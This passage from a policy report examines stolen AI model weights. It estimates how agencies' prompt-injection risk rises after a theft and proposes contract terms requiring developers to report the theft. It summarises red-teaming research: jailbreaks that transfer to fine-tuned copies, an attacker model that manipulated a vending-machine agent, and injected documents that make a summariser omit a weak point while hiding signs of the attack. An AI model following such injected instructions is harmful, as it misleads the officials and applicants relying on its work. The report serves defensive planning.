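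The agency also needs to check that it has stopped using the old model. Some products send different requests to different models, or fall back on a second model when the first is busy, so a stolen model could remain in use for a small share of the work. According to Zava, the final GSA clause requires access to a summary of these routing decisions where the system records them. The agency can search that summary for the old model's name a few days after the switch.

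## Keeping a stolen model in service under stronger protection

An agency with no replacement ready can keep using a stolen model and strengthen the protections around it. Some of that work takes an afternoon and some takes months. How much it helps depends on what else the thief took and how often attacks developed on the stolen copy also work on the agency's copy.

### What the thief has and may lack

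A developer can't revoke a stolen model the way a server's owner can cancel a stolen password, because the thief runs the model on their own computers. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encryption and access controls for weights, but these help only until someone copies the weights in readable form. After that, the developer can change only its own copies.

Besides filters and monitoring, the thief may lack the agency's system instructions, which tell the model what job to do; its retrieval data, which are files the system looks up and adds to a question; and its tool permissions, which determine whether the model can send email or change a case record. In Case A, the intruder entered only a research cluster, so the thief probably has none of the agency's settings or files. In Case B, some of them may have been on the same servers as the weights.

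Most research on how much these gaps hinder an attacker concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page that a model will read. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tuned reusable attack texts on office, banking and messaging tasks, then tested them on travel-booking tasks they had not used for tuning. The best texts worked nearly as well on the new tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but stopped working altogether against GPT-5. Not knowing the agency's task may therefore be a real obstacle for a thief if the model is strong.

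A good guess at the set-up can be enough to prepare an attack, though. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. The researchers gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After rehearsing on the simulation, the model got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 for sale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one vending machine, and the simulation was probably closer to the real agent than a thief's guess would be.

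The thief can also read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which commercial services usually hide. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a test of how much this helps an attacker, using 100 scenarios. The attacker hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries in 39% of scenarios when it could see the reasoning, compared with 27% when it could not.

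### How well attacks carry over between copies

An attack that worked once may fail the next time, even on the same model, because a model's answers vary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. When the organizers reran some of the successful attacks, those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time.

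Fine-tuning a copy changes its weights but often leaves it open to the same attacks. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each for five different tasks. They then built jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, without querying the fine-tuned copy they were attacking. Jailbreaks from a standard method worked on the copies 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the original model. Those from a method designed to carry over to fine-tuned copies worked 63% to 89% of the time, and 54% to 86% of the time on copies with compressed weights, watermarks, small add-on files or extra training on human preferences.

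The experiment closely resembles the situation of an agency whose custom model derives from stolen base weights. But the models were small, and a jailbreak differs from a document that makes a model leave out a weak point in an appeal.

A change designed to defeat attacks can do much better. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) lightly fine-tuned several open models against jailbreaks that add a short string, often nonsense, to the end of a harmful request. The average success rate of these jailbreaks fell to below 0.01%, but the result may not extend to attacks written as ordinary sentences.

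Changing a model's settings seems to matter less. Dziemian and colleagues' selected attacks worked on the model Kimi K2 35% of the time when it answered directly and 30% when it reasoned first.

Attacks carry over less reliably between models with different origins. Hofer and colleagues used the weights of Qwen3-4B to build attack texts that worked on it 48% to 61% of the time. The same texts worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak inputs on 20 open models. Jailbreaks never carried over poorly between models in their study that had very similar internal representations of text. But a different origin doesn't guarantee protection, since Tan and colleagues often saw transfer rates above 60% between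 unrelated small models.

Having the weights may help a thief less than expected. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a search that used only the model's answers succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 24% for a method that calculated changes from the weights. Random changes worked about as well as calculated ones. The thief's main advantage may be the ability to keep trying without being monitored.

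That freedom gives the thief a considerable advantage. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack a second copy of itself, with the defending copy's reasoning hidden, it found a working attack in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. Under the same condition, no other attacking model exceeded 4% within 150 tries. Someone who steals a leading model may therefore also have the best available tool for attacking it.

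### An example with numbers

Suppose an agency uses an assistant to summarize appeals, email applicants and change deadlines in case records. The assistant handles 200 appeals each working day and reads five outside documents for each, for a total of 1,000 documents a day. If two of those documents contain an attack each day, there are 200 attacks in 100 working days. If 1% of them succeed, the agency has two successful attacks.

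The 1% is within the range from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, but it could be too low. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded in 4.1% of test scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% on an open Qwen model, neither with added defenses. At 4.1%, the agency would suffer about eight successful attacks.

Suppose every attacker can rehearse on the stolen copy after the theft. If rehearsal produces a text that works on that copy for 34% of attacks, as in the Gemini test, and half of those texts also work on the agency's copy, 17% of attacks succeed. The expected number of successful attacks rises from two to 34.

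This estimate is pessimistic because Google had switched off the protections outside the model for that test, and the thief may guess the agency's set-up wrongly. If only one attack in ten came from someone with the stolen copy, the total would be about five. An ordinary customer could also make 320 tries if the developer failed to notice, so some of the danger existed before the theft. However, a thief could make more than 320 tries.

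### Less to read, less power to act

The agency should first reduce what the assistant reads and what it can do. System administrators, or the integrator that built the product, can often do this the same day by changing settings. If staff read 40% of the outside documents themselves instead of giving them to the assistant, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 34 to about 20. If the agency also removes the assistant's email access, and half of the remaining attacks needed it, the number falls to about 10.

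The case for limiting a model's permissions rests mostly on logic, since a model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from their instructions, but they did not measure the effect. Cutting permissions also doesn't stop an attacker from making the model leave the weak point out of an appeal summary, because that attack only requires the model to read and write.

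Human approval protects actions that the agency can't switch off, such as changing a deadline. Managers can introduce it within days, but a three-minute check on each of 200 appeals a day takes 10 hours of staff time. If half of the remaining attacks try to change a record, and officials stop four out of five of those, the expected number of attacks that succeed falls from about 10 to 6.

Officials need to see the proposed change and the original document, not only the assistant's account of them. Most of the contest's scenarios required attackers to keep signs of the attack out of the model's final answer, and thousands of attempts succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues also consider the logs of an agent's actions too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

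### New filters, old logs and fresh tests

The cloud host or developer can replace a filter, and an agency can add its own. Either may take days or weeks, because someone has to check that the new filter doesn't block genuine appeals. Kurakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers raised their success rate against twelve defenses from nearly zero to over 90% by adapting to them. A thief who took the filters along with the weights can adapt to them in private. A new filter removes that advantage if it is kept off the systems the intruder reached.

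The type of filter also matters. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a filter for unnatural-looking text stopped none of the jailbreaks designed to carry over, and reminding the model of its safety rules lowered their success rate by at most five percentage points. If a better filter stops half of the agency's remaining attacks, which is a guess, the expected number falls from 6 to 3.

Reviewing past logs can limit the damage from earlier attacks. If the notice arrives 30 working days after the theft, the agency may have suffered about ten successful attacks among 30,000 documents. Security staff could run those documents through an unrelated model and compare its summaries with the assistant's. If 2% differed in important ways, staff would have 600 documents to read, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. This works only if the agency or host kept the documents and the assistant's answers,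 and it would miss any attack that misled both models in the same way.

Retesting shows whether the new protections work. The agency's own evaluators or an outside firm could do it in perhaps one to three weeks. The result can depend heavily on which attacks they try. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that attacks with a fixed goal succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time on the first try in one set of tests. Attacks aimed at a wrong result close to the assigned task succeeded 13.7% of the time. An agency that relies on summaries of appeals needs a test that includes the second kind of attack.

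Scoring is another source of error. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers many models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. The agency should test the whole system with its filters on and give the attacker many tries.

### An updated model

Only the developer can supply an updated model, and a thorough update may take months. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because contestants had found some of those attacks on the older one.

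OpenAI reported a larger improvement after training GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. The new model resisted all the human-written attacks from the same contest, and fresh attacks by GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the later training of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI had first spent six months building weaker versions. A developer that already has a model like GPT-Red could respond to a theft faster than one that has to build it.

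The agency should ask what the developer changed, since routine fine-tuning may leave most attacks working. When Tan and colleagues also secretly rearranged a base model's weights before fine-tuning it, the success rate of their own jailbreaks fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. The rearrangement doesn't alter the model's answers by itself, so it helps only if fine-tuning follows. In Case C, where the thief has the fine-tuned model, the developer would have to rearrange the base weights and fine-tune again.

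An update may also lose some of its value over time. Angell and colleagues found that training one model on another's harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer better between them. A thief with an ordinary account on the new version might train the stolen model on its answers for this purpose. The developer could look for the thief's requests, since they would pass through its servers.

If the update reduces the attack success rate by the same proportion as the change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro did, the expected number of successful attacks falls to about one.

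| Stage | Assumption | Expected successes in 100 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 1% of 200 attacks succeed | 2 |
| After the theft | 17% succeed | 34 |
| Less outside text | Staff read 40% of documents themselves | 20 |
| Fewer permissions | Half of the remaining attacks needed email | 10 |
| Human approval | Officials stop 40% of the rest | 6 |
| New filter | It stops half of the rest | 3 |
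| Log review and retest | No direct effect on new attacks | 3 |
| Updated model | Success falls by about two-thirds | 1 |

The final figure is lower than the one before the theft because most of these measures would also have helped before the theft. It may be too low, because the calculation treats each measure as independent, but an attack subtle enough to get past a filter may also be more likely to get past an official.

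### What a useful notice contains

To choose among these measures, the agency needs facts that often only the developer or the cloud host has. A useful notice would give:

- The exact version of the stolen model, and which other versions the developer trained from the same weights. The agency can then tell whether its own model is an identical copy, a close relative or unrelated. A product name isn't enough, because one name may cover several versions.
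- The components the intruder reached, such as the base weights, an agency's fine-tuned add-on or an unreleased successor. If the successor was on the same system, moving to it may not help.
- Whether the intruder also took filters, system instructions or collections of attacks from safety testing. Stolen filters need replacing. Stolen attack collections make a thief more dangerous: in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, a weaker attacker hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 27% of scenarios with a stock of earlier strategies and in 9% without one.
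- The earliest date on which the intruder could have copied the weights, as well as the date of discovery. In the example, a log review that started 20 working days too late would miss about seven successful attacks.
- How certain the developer is about each of these points, and when it expects to know more or to supply an update.

In Case D, the developer may have to answer "unknown" to several of these questions. The agency can still cut permissions and exposure that day, since both are easy to reverse. It can wait for better evidence before paying for new filters or a full retest.

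## Arguments for and against an express duty to report weight theft

Most existing rules require notice of a theft of weights only if it also endangers government data or has already hurt someone. An express duty would make the theft reportable in its own right. The argument for one has four premises:

1. A theft raises the customer's risk even when the thief takes no data.
2. A customer that knows about the theft can reduce that risk.
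3. Existing rules do not reliably produce the notice.
4. The benefit of the notice exceeds its cost.

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, come closest to endorsing this argument. They want the law to cover model theft "even in the absence of harm", because officials would learn little new from reports that companies file only after a disaster. Companies would report to government authorities, which could then warn vulnerable companies. Arnold and Llerena do not call for notifying each customer directly.

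### Risk to a customer that has lost no data

Open-weight models are a counterexample to the first premise, since agencies can use them even though their weights are public. More than 230 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, defended open-weight models in a July letter described in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

But an agency that uses an open model already knows that outsiders have the weights, while one that uses a closed model can learn this after a secret theft only if it is notified. The companies also wrote in their letter that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", partly because intruders can breach them. They were arguing for open models, not for a duty to notify, but an agency can hardly assume that closed weights will stay secret when companies that hold such weights warn of breaches.

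A foreign government that steals a leading model probably wants its abilities more than it wants to mislead an appeals office. The theft may add almost no risk for an agency that uses the model to draft press releases. The first premise is therefore true only for some customers, mainly those whose model reads text from outsiders or can act on its own. But the vendor often doesn't know which customers those are, so it makes sense to notify every customer and let each judge its own risk.

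### What notice adds to ordinary precautions

A better objection to the second premise is that a careful agency should already be limiting a model's permissions and checking its work, because both are useful whether or not anyone has stolen the weights.

But precautions take staff time, and a theft can change which ones are worthwhile. On the pessimistic assumptions used earlier, the agency whose assistant handles 200 appeals a day would suffer two successful attacks per 100 working days before a theft and 34 after one. If the agency removed the assistant's email access and staff spent a minute per appeal sending the messages themselves, this would take about 333 hours of staff time over 100 days. If half of the attacks needed email, the change would prevent one successful attack in that period before a theft and 17 after one.

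In normal times, the precaution is therefore worth taking only if a successful attack would take the agency more than 333 hours to put right. After a theft, the threshold falls to about 20 hours, or about 130 if only one attacker in ten has the stolen copy. If an attack would take 200 hours to put right, an official who doesn't know about the theft would reasonably leave the email access on, which would be a mistake at either of the lower thresholds.

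Some measures make little sense for a customer that has not been notified of a theft. An agency would not normally reread a month of old summaries for signs of tampering without a reason to suspect that month.

### Overlapping rules

Industry groups have said that federal contractors already have too many reporting duties. In *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, its response to GSA's March draft, the Coalition for Government Procurement asked GSA to delete the incident paragraph. It argued that contractors already had to report incidents affecting sensitive or controlled government information, that FedRAMP had its own procedures, and that CISA's rule for critical infrastructure would soon add another 72-hour deadline. In its August comments on the June draft, submitted under the name Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, it asked for a single trigger so that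 one incident would not produce several reports on conflicting schedules.

Duplication is a good objection to a second report in Case B, where the intruder entered a region full of government data. The objection is much weaker in Case A, because the contract duties the Coalition listed mostly protect government information and the research cluster held none. The Coalition objected to duplicate reporting without taking a position on stolen weights.

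The Coalition's fallback proposal in the spring would have limited reports to incidents "impacting AI systems used in performance of this contract". A vendor could argue that copying weights from a research cluster has no impact on the system the agency uses. An agency could answer that the weights are the system, or most of it. Anyone adopting that wording would need to specify in the text whether copying weights counts as an impact.

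CISA's final rule could cover Case A, but the report would go to CISA, which has no reliable list of the agencies using a given model. Waiting for the rule would make more sense if the aim were only to inform the government as a whole.

### Costs to vendors and agencies

BSA objected that the June draft's daily updates would take staff away from the investigation, often when there was nothing new to report, and proposed periodic updates instead. This is a reasonable criticism of how GSA designed the duty, and the problem is easy to fix.

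Small firms have a more general complaint. ACT, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, says in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that small companies often lack the legal departments needed to interpret vague contract terms. It asked GSA to analyze the clause's effect on such companies and provide technical help. PSC also warned of a disproportionate burden and asked for a phased timetable. Both groups were commenting on the whole clause, most of which does not concern theft.

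A duty limited to secret weights would affect few small firms. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet doesn't hold the weights, and one that uses an unmodified open model has no secret weights to lose. The main exception is a small firm that has trained a specialized model, as some of ACT's members have. Such a firm would have to file a report only after a serious break-in, and the first report could fit on a page.

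Vendors might also leave the federal market, and the government would lose access to good models. Even after GSA narrowed its clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of it could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. But a large developer seems very unlikely to give up government sales over this one duty. Under the European code of practice, many leading developers have already agreed to report such thefts to a regulator within five days, so they have already promised to do much of the work of preparing a notice.

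If an express duty to report weight theft begins when a company discovers an intruder, it gives companies a reason not to look for one. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar problem with duties that depend on risk assessments. Without minimum requirements for the assessments, companies have a reason to do them badly or skip them. An express duty to report theft therefore needs a minimum standard for recording who has opened the weights.

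Agencies can also respond badly to a notice. An alarmed office might replace a well-tested model with a worse one, and the harm could easily exceed the danger from the theft. This risk is a reason to put useful facts in the notice, but only a weak reason to withhold it, since the office is free to do nothing. The fourth premise seems right for a narrow duty, but it would be doubtful for one that required daily reports about every anomaly.

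### Where an express duty could come from

Senator Gillibrand's pending bill would create most of the duty by statute for military customers, but it would not help civilian agencies. Their nearest opportunity to obtain such a duty is the formal rulemaking that GSA plans for its AI clause. The process will include a public comment period, but Will reported in October that GSA had not set dates. Meanwhile, people can send GSA comments through a website.

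Writing the duty into a prime contract is easier than making it bind the developer, which may be two companies away. Palantir, which offers customers other companies' models on its platform, told GSA that it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected to putting duties on a publisher of open models that never receives government data. Each company was protecting its own position, but together their comments fairly describe the problem, which is that the reseller can't see a theft and the developer may have no contract with the government.

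Congress has made flow-downs harder for military purchases. BSA points to section 1824 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which will limit the clauses the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products and services to those on a list, once the Pentagon publishes it. BSA argues that the limit would also apply when military offices order through GSA's contracts. If so, a notice clause that isn't on the list might bind a developer when a civilian agency orders its model but not when a military office orders the same model through the same reseller. Whoever drafts the duty should get it onto the list or have Congress require it directly.

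The Coalition's August comments more promisingly suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model developers and publish a list of those it had accepted, from which contractors could choose. The Coalition wanted to spare its members from negotiating with companies that refuse to change their standard terms. The arrangement could also give the government a promise of notice directly from the developer, however many companies stood between them. GSA already has government-wide agreements with some leading developers, and it has far more bargaining power than one agency buying through a reseller.

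### Central notice, direct notice and early warnings

A developer could report to one central body, such as CISA, which would alert government customers, or it could notify each customer directly. Under either system, it could send a short early warning first and a full report later.

A central office makes leaks easier to prevent. If 40 agencies use a model and each names three contacts, direct notice reaches 120 people, and one of them may tell a reporter or write about it in an email account the intruder can read. A central office can limit who knows, but only until it alerts everyone. It can also be slow. After the theft of F5's source code, part of the government knew for more than a month before CISA told agencies what to do. Under either system, an early warning reduces the damage from a leak because it reveals that someone broke in, but not which defenses failed.

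The number of false alarms depends more on what triggers a report than on who receives it. BSA wants the 72 hours to start at "a confirmed determination that a reportable incident has occurred", not when software first flags an anomaly. IT-ISAC, a group through which technology companies share threat information, objected to an earlier federal proposal to require reports within eight hours that an incident "may have occurred", calling it unreasonable and unworkable. Agencies worry, by contrast, that a vendor will wait for certainty and never get it.

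The two sides may be closer than they seem, because a contract can define the incident to be confirmed as either theft or unauthorized access. In the earlier timeline, an engineer found an intruder on the storage server on day 3, investigators thought copying was probable on day 20, and the FBI found the files on day 45. If the contract defines the incident as theft, BSA's rule could delay the notice until after day 45. If it defines the incident as unauthorized access to a system that stores weights, the developer has confirmed it on day 3, and the notice is due on day 6. An agency can accept BSA's standard of proof as long as the contract uses the second definition.

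Direct notice from the developer works badly for classified customers. The developer may not know that a military or intelligence office runs its model in a classified region, and the office may not be allowed to tell the developer. A central body with cleared staff can pass an unclassified report into those networks. It can also act as the go-between when an intelligence agency discovers the theft and the developer's staff aren't cleared to learn how. For civilian use, direct notice is better because the customer agency's security staff can question the investigators.

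A developer can notify its own customers but often doesn't know who an integrator's customers are. CISA could notify the affected agencies only if it had a record of which agencies use which version of a model. Agencies could add the exact version to the inventories of AI uses that they already compile each year. Until they do, a developer should report both to the customers it knows and to a central body such as CISA.

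A company that expects its notice to be used against it in a lawsuit will disclose as little as it can. CIRCIA protects companies from lawsuits based solely on their having filed a required report, and exempts those reports from public-records requests. A contract clause can't stop outsiders from suing, but the agency can agree not to treat the notice by itself as proof of poor security, as the Defense Department already does. BSA also asked GSA not to hold contractors responsible for another company's noncompliance unless they actually knew of it. If that standard applied to theft, a reseller would be liable for withholding a warning but not for failing to discover a break-in at the developer. A vendor that broke a security promise should still face the consequences, even if it reported the theft on time.

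### Elements of a clause

The following terms combine direct notice with a central copy, and an early warning with a later report.

| Element | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Unauthorized access to a system or account that can read the unpublished weights of a model the agency uses, or of one trained from the same weights; or credible evidence that an outsider has a copy |
| Threshold | The company has confirmed the access; it need not have confirmed copying |
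| Deadline | 72 hours after the company's security staff confirm the access or receive the evidence; each company in the chain then has 24 hours to pass the notice on |
| Recipients | The agency's named security contact and the contracting officer, with a copy to CISA or, for military customers, the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center |
| Confidentiality | First contact by telephone; officials may share the notice within the government to protect its systems; any law enforcement request for delay must be in writing and name an official who will deal with the agency |
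| Liability | The notice is not by itself evidence of inadequate security; false statements, late notice and broken security promises remain actionable |
| Follow-up | Updates weekly and whenever an important fact changes; a full report within 30 days that states what remains unknown |
| Records | Logs of access to the weights for as long as an agency uses them and for a year afterward |

The trigger excludes open-weight models and distillation. The phrase "trained from the same weights" is meant to cover closely related models, since an attack developed on one may work on another. If a developer trained every new model from the last one, the phrase could become too broad, and an agency might receive notices about a model several generations old. The parties could limit the phrase to versions released in the past two years.

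The last row is there partly because ACT found a conflict in GSA's June draft, which required contractors to delete government data when a contract ended and also to preserve evidence for 90 days after an incident. If a break-in came shortly before the end of the contract, a vendor might have to break one rule to follow the other. The clause should state that preservation comes first.

In Case A, the developer would have to notify the agency within 72 hours of confirming that the intruder had reached the research cluster's copy of the weights, even though the cluster held no government data. This is the main change from existing rules. The duty still applies only if the developer has agreed to the clause. If a cloud host runs the model and the developer has refused any government terms, the clause gives the agency no right to be notified, and the agency would have to decide before buying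 whether it can accept that.

Case B would already require a report under many contracts, and the clause should let the vendor use one report for both purposes. The clause would also require the report to cover the weights. A host that concluded the intruder had seen no agency data could no longer close the matter without reporting it.

In Case C, the agency whose data went into the fine-tuned model would receive notice. Agencies using the general version would also receive notice if the thief could read the base weights, but they should not learn whose custom model the thief took, because the fact that an agency built one may be sensitive. If the thief reached only the small add-on file, the other agencies have lost nothing and need no notice.

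In Case D, the hardest test, the developer would have to report on day 6 that someone had reached the weights and that it didn't know whether they had copied them. By day 45 the agency would have received about five weekly updates, compared with 39 daily ones under GSA's June draft. The 30-day report would come due before the FBI found the files, so the developer would have to say in it that copying was probable but unproved. If the files never turned up, copying would remain unproved, and the agency would have to decide how long to keep paying for extra precautions against a theft that may not have happened.
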